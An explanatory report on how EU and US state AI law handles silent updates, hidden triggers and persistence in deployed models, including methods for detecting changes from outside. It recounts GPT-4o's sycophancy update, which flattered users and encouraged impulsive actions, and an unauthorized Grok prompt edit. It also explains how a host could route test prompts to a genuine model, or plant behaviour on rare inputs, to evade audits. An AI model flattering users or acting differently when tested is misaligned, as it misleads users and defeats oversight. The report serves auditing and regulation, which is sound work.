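# How regulation handles undisclosed model changes, hidden triggers and unexplained persistence in AI systems

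## The parts of a deployed AI system and the rules that apply to them

An AI chatbot usually has several components, often run by different companies. The main component is a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. It is combined with written instructions, filters, collections of documents and records of earlier conversations. The deployed system is all of these components together, which produce the answer a user sees. After release, companies continue to retrain the model, rewrite the instructions or adjust the filters, sometimes without announcing it.

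Since 2024 the European Union and three US states have passed laws on the most capable models, and the EU law also covers uses of AI that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Much of this law relies on a company testing its model and giving a written description of it to a regulator, a customer or the public. The description is useful only while it matches the system in use, and it can fail to match in three ways.

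An undisclosed change, or silent update, materially affects what users get without public notice tied to a named version and date. For example, a homework helper that used to give hints starts giving full solutions, under the same name and with no announcement. A hidden trigger is an input or circumstance that switches on behaviour nobody has disclosed to users and overseers, as when a shopping assistant compares products fairly until a question mentions a particular brand. Unexplained persistence means that a behaviour, stored state, running process or model version remains after it should have ended, for no established reason. For example, a user deletes her chat history, but a month later the assistant still mentions her nut allergy and the company cannot work out why.

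### From question to answer

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's help chatbot whether she can get a refund for a cancelled flight. The airline is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its work. It uses a model developed by another company, the provider, and reaches that model through a host, a company that runs other companies' models on its own computers. The airline's software sends the passenger's question to the host through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another.

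The request names a model, often by an alias, which is a stable label that can point to different versions over time. The host's software looks up which version the alias currently points to. A router may then choose between models, sending an easy question to a small, cheap one and a hard question to a larger one. The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. For example, the airline might instruct the model to discuss only travel and never promise compensation. The software may also fetch passages from the airline's refund rules, a step called retrieval, and add notes from the passenger's earlier chats, which are the system's memory.

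All of this text then goes through the model's weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, one of the new state laws, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A model with tools can look up the booking before it answers. Separate programs called filters check the incoming question and the draft answer for prohibited or dangerous content, and either check can end in a refusal.

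Each of these parts can change independently, and different people control them. The airline's web team can edit the system prompt in an afternoon. The provider can train the model further, or release a new version and point the alias to it. The host can tighten a filter. The airline's legal department can replace the refund document, and the passenger can delete her own history. Any of these changes could turn a yes about the refund into a no, and they would all look the same to the passenger.

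In *Silent Updates*, a study of nine model providers and seven hosts, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to deployed AI systems into three layers. The model layer holds the weights, and changes there include further training and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost. The system layer consists of the prompt, filters, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computation the model may use for an answer. The surface layer is the product through which a person uses the model, such as a consumer chatbot or the API. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current regulation applies mainly to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer. This fairly describes the rules for general-purpose models. It fits the EU's high-risk rules less well because those cover whole systems, but they do not yet apply.

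### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that always refers to that version. OpenAI's "gpt-5" is an alias and "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is a snapshot. Customers who use an alias get each new version without rewriting any software, but they can't tell from the name which version they are using. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. Google tells business customers in its documentation that a Gemini alias moves to each new stable version as soon as there is one.

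A customer who wants stability can request a specific snapshot by name if the provider allows it. All nine providers in the study exposed dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only five documented an identifier that a customer can pin, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. Seven of the providers also run a consumer chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed the exact snapshot behind it. A single rater scored the providers from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then audited the evidence, so some counts could be off by one. The finding that no provider disclosed its chatbot's snapshot is less likely to be a scoring error, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. An identifier without a date can still refer to a fixed snapshot, and Anthropic has used such identifiers since its Claude 4.6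 generation.

Pinning a snapshot fixes the model's weights but not the rest of the system, so a customer can still get different answers if the host changes a filter or someone edits the prompt. The snapshot's identifier is also only the provider's claim about which model it is serving, and customers normally cannot check it. Replicate goes further than the other six hosts by labeling each deployment with a content hash, a string computed from the files that changes if they change. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that Replicate is serving exactly the same files.

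### Providers, hosts and deployers

The company that hosts a model can affect the answers it gives. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently depending on where the customer bought access. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Groq, for example, serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Customers can also go on using a model through another host after its provider has retired it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later.

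These words have a narrower meaning in EU law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. It defines a deployer as whoever uses an AI system under its own authority. The airline may well be both under these definitions. If it commissioned the chatbot and launched it under its own brand, it is the provider of the system, while the company that trained the model remains the provider of the model. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* makes the same distinction and notes that obligations may apply to both the system and the model.

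It is harder to tell which role a host has under the Act. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, lists the Act's operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The closest match is a distributor, which makes an AI *system* available on the EU market, but a host often supplies only a model. The definition alone does not settle whether supplying a model is enough to make a host a distributor.

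A company can also change roles. For example, if it turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider of that system. The original provider no longer has that role but must cooperate, under the amended Article 25 in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the official text. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one.

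### Four kinds of instrument

Lawmakers and companies use four kinds of instrument to keep track of deployed systems. Documentation describes a model or system, how its developer built it and how it performed in tests. A change log is a dated list of what the company changed in each version. An incident report is a notice to an authority, usually due by a deadline, that something has gone seriously wrong. An audit right lets someone outside the company examine the system, the records or the company's compliance.

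Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the Californian and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risk management, whereas Illinois also requires verification by an independent third party. That difference matters a good deal for changes that a company has not noticed or would rather not mention.

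### Which rules apply in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts begin to apply at different times. Duties for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products, began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The most capable models are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and carry extra duties.

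The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises these models. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall took effect only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December 2026, a model released in autumn 2025 is fully subject to enforcement, while one released in spring 2025 still has eight months left in its grace period.

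The Code of Practice belongs to this part of the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the AI Office published it on 10 July 2025. Providers may sign all or some of its chapters to show that they comply. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way and explain it to the AI Office. Signatories can still be fined, but Latham & Watkins note that the AI Office will take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets the amount.

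High-risk systems follow a separate timetable. They are systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, or systems that are part of products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the core duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products. Lawmakers gave late technical standards and unfinished national supervision as the reasons. The duties are already law but do not yet apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) stresses that the Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models as they were.

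The delay also matters for undisclosed changes, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. For other systems, applying the duties will depend on someone noticing and recording a significant change.

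National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office has sole authority over a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, and over systems within the very largest online platforms and search engines. The rule for companies that build both has exceptions in several fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. A recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model therefore has two supervisors, one for the tool and one for the model.

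In the United States, the three state laws cover frontier models, which require the most computation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement and the duty to publish a safety framework start on 1 January 2028. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level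 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Law firms disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The disclosure duties, which Illinois largely copied from the other two states, look more like a national standard, while the audit requirements look more like a patchwork. The question is still somewhat academic in December 2026 because only California's law is in operation.

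| Regime | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk | Applies; models from before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | AI Office, with power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of systems for listed uses or in regulated products | Law, but core duties apply only from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) and 2 August 2028 (products) | National market surveillance authorities; AI Office for some systems |
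| Code of Practice | Providers that choose to sign | In operation, voluntary | No penalties of its own; AI Office considers it when fining under the Act |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Applies since 1 January 2026 | California Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, chiefly large ones | Not yet; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New York Attorney General, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
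| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models; framework and audit duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Not yet; takes effect on 1 January 2027, framework and audits on 1 January 2028 | Illinois Attorney General |

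## What counts as an undisclosed change, and how outsiders can detect one

### Silent updates and update opacity

Under Abraham and Bucknall's general definition, an update is silent if it materially affects what users see and isn't publicly disclosed. To score companies, they use the stricter wording introduced earlier, which requires the notice to name a version and a date. Suppose a company publicly posts an undated note saying it has improved its assistant's tone. A customer whose software started failing on a Tuesday can't tell whether that change explains the failure.

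Neither wording depends on which part of the system changed or on what anyone intended. For Abraham and Bucknall, an undisclosed change to a safety filter or a routing rule counts even if the weights stay the same.

Update opacity is a related problem on the user's side. It occurs when expert users cannot say, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) takes this definition from Hatherley's earlier work. For example, a radiologist's software marks a scan as suspicious in March and the same scan as normal in May, and she can't explain the difference. Perhaps nobody recorded what changed. Or the record may be in documentation that she has no time to read while a patient waits, or that she has read but found too technical to use.

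A company that publishes a dated release note avoids a silent update but can still cause update opacity, because the note may not help the radiologist. Ferrario and Hatherley also argue against announcing every change, since users would soon have too many notices to read. They want companies to disclose the changes that affect whether a particular group of users can still justifiably rely on the system. This makes "materially" hard to apply. An instruction to write shorter answers hardly matters to someone who wants a recipe, but it may matter a good deal to a programmer.

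### Other reasons for a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each one partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers within a minute. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, but in practice the answers can still vary. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites work that traces this variation to the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. A single different answer is therefore very weak evidence that the model has changed.

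An outage is usually easier to recognize than an undisclosed change, because the user gets an error message or no response, whereas a changed system keeps answering. An announced release can change answers as much as a silent update, but users can look it up. An announcement doesn't mean that anyone has reassessed the risks, however. For *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, a policy organisation, examined 143 changelogs that five large developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. It judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% concentrated on safety and security.

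Users also change what they send, often without realizing it. A rephrased question, a longer conversation or a new entry in the assistant's memory can alter the answer. A careful tester starts each request in an empty conversation, with memory off and identical text and settings.

### Four documented cases

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have published their own accounts of four cases, which together cover eight separate changes.

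| Change | Layer | Origin | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update in ChatGPT | Model | Provider's decision | 24 to 29 April 2025 |
| Edit to Grok's prompt on X | System (prompt) | Insider without authority, according to xAI | A few hours on 14 May 2025 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | System (routing) | Accident | From 5 August 2025; fix deployed from 4 September, complete on 18 September |
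| Stray characters in Claude's answers | System (serving software) | Accident | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
| Compiler bug in Claude's choice of tokens | System (serving software) | Accident | Late August to 4 September 2025 for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | System (computation per answer) | Provider's decision | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning in Claude Code | System (conversation history) | Provider's decision, made harmful by a bug | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
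| Length limits in Claude Code's prompt | System (prompt) | Provider's decision | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a routine update to GPT-4o that unexpectedly led the model to flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had trained the model further, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It edited the system prompt that night as a quick fix and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

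OpenAI knew about the update but had not understood its main effect. It expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. The update was not completely secret, but users had no notice of the change that mattered to them until after OpenAI had started to reverse it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok bot on X, according to the xAI statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them.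 xAI gave its explanation late the next day, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day.

Anyone on X could see this change, but its cause could be known only inside xAI. The company said that the edit was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process, but it did not name the person or publish the exact edit, so outsiders cannot verify this. It had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and Trump spread misinformation (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, which helps outsiders detect changes only if the published prompt is the one in use. The software developer Simon Willison later noticed that a line xAI blamed for antisemitic answers was missing from the published history,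 and he criticized the company for updating the prompts by hand.

Anthropic's bugs of August and September 2025 were accidents. The company's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Anthropic sent some short requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. A second bug put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token.

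Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. Its own evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. By 9 September, Anthropic's status page gave dates for some of the bugs, as Willison (2025) recorded that day, and Anthropic published its postmortem on 17 September. The bugs count as undisclosed changes, even though they were unintentional, because there was no public notice of them for most of the time they were active.

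The changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, are harder to classify under the definition. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because users had complained about long delays. It explained why in a dialog inside the product, so the change was not silent for users who saw it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dialog named a version and a date. Second, the company meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Third, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of messages. Later tests with a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop in performance on one of them.

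Anthropic shipped the length limits alongside its new Opus 4.7 model, but they also affected people still using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Those users had no obvious reason to connect worse results with the launch of a model they weren't using. Anthropic knew about all three changes but was slow to discover their effects, and it published its explanation only in late April. Fortune (2026) reported that by then several customers said they had cancelled, and some complained that the company had "gaslit" them.

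The origin of a change affects what a rule can do about it. A company can announce a change it decided to make, but not a bug or an insider's edit it hasn't discovered. A duty to disclose would therefore have to come with access controls and monitoring of the live system. The origin is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and xAI says its employee acted without permission. Both statements may well be true, but the companies hold the evidence.

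### Repeating the same prompts

The simplest way to look for a change from outside is to send a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and compare the results. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts on 1 March and counts 40 refusals, or 4%. On 1 June she sends 1,000 prompts again and counts 70, or 7%. If the system had not changed, the best estimate of its refusal rate would be 110 out of 2,000, or 5.5%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far apart two such rates typically fall by chance, would be:

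√(0.055 × 0.945 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0102

The standard error is about 1.02 percentage points, so the observed rise of 3 points is about 2.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, only about 3 times in 1,000. The size of the rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 5 points. With only 100 prompts at each date, the same 3-point rise, from 4 refusals to 7, would be only 0.9 standard errors, which is very little evidence of a change.

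The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. If the tester uses the same prompts both times, which is the better design, she should count the prompts that switched in each direction. For example, if 45 prompts went from an answer to a refusal and 15 went the other way, the difference is (45 − 15)/√60, or about 3.9 standard errors. She also has to allow for repeated testing. A monitor that runs every day and raises an alarm at the usual 5% level will produce about 18 false alarms a year on a system that never changes.

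The tester can conclude that something changed, as long as her own prompts and settings stayed the same, but she can't tell which layer changed. She also can't tell from the refusal rate whether the change was deliberate, or whether it made the system worse, since the extra refusals might all be for dangerous requests. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* describes the same difficulty in real deployments. The study probed systems for 30 days and compared hosts and languages. Behaviour varied, but the study could not attribute the variation to a particular mechanism because no public record tied the live system to a specific evaluated version.

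An outsider who notices a change in a model alias can narrow down the cause a little by running the same prompts on a pinned snapshot. If only the alias's results have changed, the provider has probably moved it to another snapshot. If the pinned snapshot's results have changed too, a filter or a hidden instruction is more likely, although the provider could also have altered the model served under that snapshot's name.

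### Comparing whole answers

Counting refusals misses any change that doesn't affect them. Researchers have also tracked accuracy, as Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did in 2023 when they compared versions of ChatGPT on benchmarks. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out that such audits use multiple-choice or short-answer questions at low temperature, so they check little more than the model's most likely answer on a narrow range of tasks. They could miss a large change in how the model handles long programs or conversations. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between systems that are wrong in different ways. Gao and colleagues found that one version of a Llama model wrote incorrect code and another wrote nonsense, and both scored badly.

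Their alternative, model equality testing, compares the full range of answers. A tester collects several answers to each prompt from the system and several from a reference, which can be the original weights or the same API at an earlier date. She lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. Averaging these counts gives a distance between the two samples:

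distance = similarity within sample A + similarity within sample B − 2 × similarity between A and B

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. To see whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is greater than 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the systems differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

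In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered models, so it missed a typical alteration in more than a fifth of trials. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at detecting a modest reduction in numerical precision, from 32 to 16 bits. It had a power of 100% against the substitution of an unrelated model.

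Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one Llama model on one host's service, in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. The false-alarm rate was set at 1%, so chance alone would be expected to flag fewer than one of the 31. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed any optimization that would alter the answers. All the endpoints hosted by Together AI, Azure and Deepinfra passed. The researchers disclosed that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI.

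Meta publishes its Llama weights, which makes such an audit possible. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 or Claude, so an outsider has to compare the models' current answers with answers saved earlier. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by comparing linguistic features of the two sets of texts with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires a reference model that the tester can run. It uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest host could recognize test prompts and send them to the genuine model.

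Model equality testing can miss a change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test, at the 5% significance level, to unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. It warns that a pass doesn't certify that a service is faithfully providing the claimed model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. The sample would very probably miss a behaviour planted to appear on a rare input.

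Testing whole answers is also expensive, because each test needs many requests. Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost with a method that reads only the first token of each answer. They look for "border inputs", short prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input can produce either of the two. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, so that the model gives the same token every time.

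The tester first sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those whose outputs vary, called border inputs. She samples each of these 50 times as a baseline, and later sends each one three more times to check for a change. A single border input would be unreliable because three draws from an even two-way tie are identical a quarter of the time, so an unchanged model would often look changed. With five independent border inputs, all five would each give the same output three times in only about 1 in 1,000 checks of an unchanged model.

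The researchers tested the new method on nine small open models that they had deliberately altered. It scored 0.9 on a standard measure of detection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with hourly checks that would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at the same cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. The new method needs border inputs, which the researchers found on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. It also fails where the host hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too.

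They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection from a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The test alone could not have shown that this change was disclosed. Two others may be related to Together AI's announced replacement of a DeepSeek model. The researchers name no matching notice for the remaining five. All 53 endpoints were inexpensive and suited the method, so the result is not an estimate of how often AI services change in general.

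More sensitive tests also make it harder to define what counts as an undisclosed change. The method scored 0.87 even when the researchers had trained a model on a single example, a change few users would notice. A statistically significant change isn't necessarily material, so someone still has to judge whether it affects what people use the system for.

Even a sensitive test would have missed much of what happened in the four company cases. Anthropic says the Claude Code changes did not affect its API, so a monitor on the API would have found nothing. OpenAI and xAI say their changes were to ChatGPT and the Grok bot on X, where a tester has less control over the settings. The routing error did affect Anthropic's API, but only 0.8% of requests, so a sample of 1,000 would have included about eight affected requests, and many of those would have received an ordinary-looking answer. Contracts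 can also hinder testing, since six of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

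## Which changes set off a legal duty

A company may have no duty to tell anyone that its AI system has changed, even when a statistical test shows that it has. The duty depends on which law covers the system, who made the change and usually how serious the change is. The EU has separate criteria for high-risk systems, for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model, and for signatories of the Code of Practice. California has its own criteria for frontier models.

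### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment under Article 43(4). If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

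CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If its personnel department also started using the tool to judge current staff for promotion, fed it performance reviews and attendance data, and added a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates, that would probably be a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider. Other changes are harder to classify, such as when the department retrains the tool on the past year's applications or lowers the shortlist cut-off through settings the vendor supplied, or when the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that has quite different accuracy. CERRE is a think tank, and the paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, although the paper's author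 takes sole responsibility for it.

In harder cases, the answer depends partly on what the provider wrote in the original assessment. If the provider assessed a wide range of future changes, it can make them later without repeating the assessment. Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. CERRE notes that such changes must still stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. For example, a vendor could plan to retrain its recruitment tool every month and specify the largest gap in accuracy between men and women that it will accept. A retrained version with a larger gap would fall outside the plan.

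For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the list of planned changes beforehand. The provider also has some incentive to make the list broad.

The test applies to the whole system, so a change to the prompt or a filter can count. CERRE says official guidance should cover changes such as revised system prompts, reconfigured filters and different safety thresholds. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The guide also lets manufacturers reuse tests of unaffected parts after a substantial modification.

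Assessing each system separately can miss a change that affects several of them. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of surgery and a second that uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The first program's provider retrains it on data from newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The estimates now mean something slightly different, so the alarm program may perform worse even though it is unchanged and neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

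An ordinary chatbot usually has no conformity assessment to compare a change with. It comes under the high-risk rules only when someone gives it a high-risk purpose, for instance by building a CV-filtering tool on it. A company that does so becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not changed the model. CERRE finds the position less clear when personnel staff use a general assistant only to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves.

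None of this is enforceable yet, but the concept of substantial modification will matter as soon as the core high-risk duties apply. Under Recital 177 of the Act, the "significant change" that brings an older high-risk system under the rules is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A different test applies to a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this downstream modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission assumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single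 arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

A fine-tune, or round of further training, that uses 5 × 10²² operations is only 0.1% of the original computation and would have to be more than 330 times larger to reach the threshold. Its effects could still be large. Computation per token is about the same in both kinds of training, so if the original model learned from 20 trillion tokens, the fine-tune could cover about 20 billion, far more than a company would need to make a model stop refusing a particular type of request. The threshold is based on the amount of training, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior has changed.

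A modifier who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and cannot estimate it, uses a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for any other model. Oddly, this means the same fine-tune of 5 × 10²² operations would exceed the threshold if the company had applied it to a model without systemic risk whose training compute was unknown.

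The sources differ on how firm the threshold is. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) calls it an "indicative criterion". On that reading, a small fine-tune that gave a model a dangerous new capability could still make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats modifiers as providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. The first reading fits the underlying test better because that test concerns the change in the model, but a company that relied on the FAQ would have a reasonable defence.

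Anyone who modifies a model enough to become its new provider usually has to document only that modification. Models with systemic risk are the exception. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a modified version of such a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk.

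Orrick points out that the threshold applies only to downstream companies, not to the original provider. For the provider's own changes, Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission introduced the idea of a model's "lifecycle", which begins with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider does to the model after that run, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. A developer could retrain its model with half the original computation and sell the result under a new version number, and it would legally be the same model.

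The developer's duties continue throughout the model's lifecycle, including the duty to keep its documentation up to date. But an update does not by itself set off the duties that come with a new model. If the same principle applies to the Act's transition rules, a model released in spring 2025 would keep its grace period until August 2027, even after extensive retraining in 2026.

Article 25 covers high-risk systems, while the compute threshold applies to general-purpose models. Abraham and Bucknall conflate the two rules when they describe the threshold as a test of substantial modification under Article 25. A company can trigger one rule without coming close to triggering the other. The retailer in the earlier example could become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything. Abraham and Bucknall are right, though, that the threshold has little to do with changes to prompts,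 filters or routing.

### When a signatory must update its Model Report

The most specific EU trigger for original providers of models with systemic risk is Measure 7.6 in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues drafted in 2025. A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined".

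The Code gives examples of such grounds. The model's capabilities or propensities may have changed materially through further training, access to new tools or more computation per answer. People may be using the model in new ways, or other companies may have built it into new kinds of products. Other examples are a serious incident, a near miss, a better evaluation method, and a condition that the signatory listed in advance as one that would invalidate its justification. The list is broader than the one-third rule because none of these grounds depends on the amount of training.

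The deadline depends on how the need for an update arose. If a signatory deliberately changes a model and the change requires an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. It must then give the AI Office access to the new report within five business days of confirming it. Confirming the report means approving it under the signatory's own procedures, so the five days start at approval, not when the model changes or someone notices the change. The AI Office can accept a further delay of up to 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

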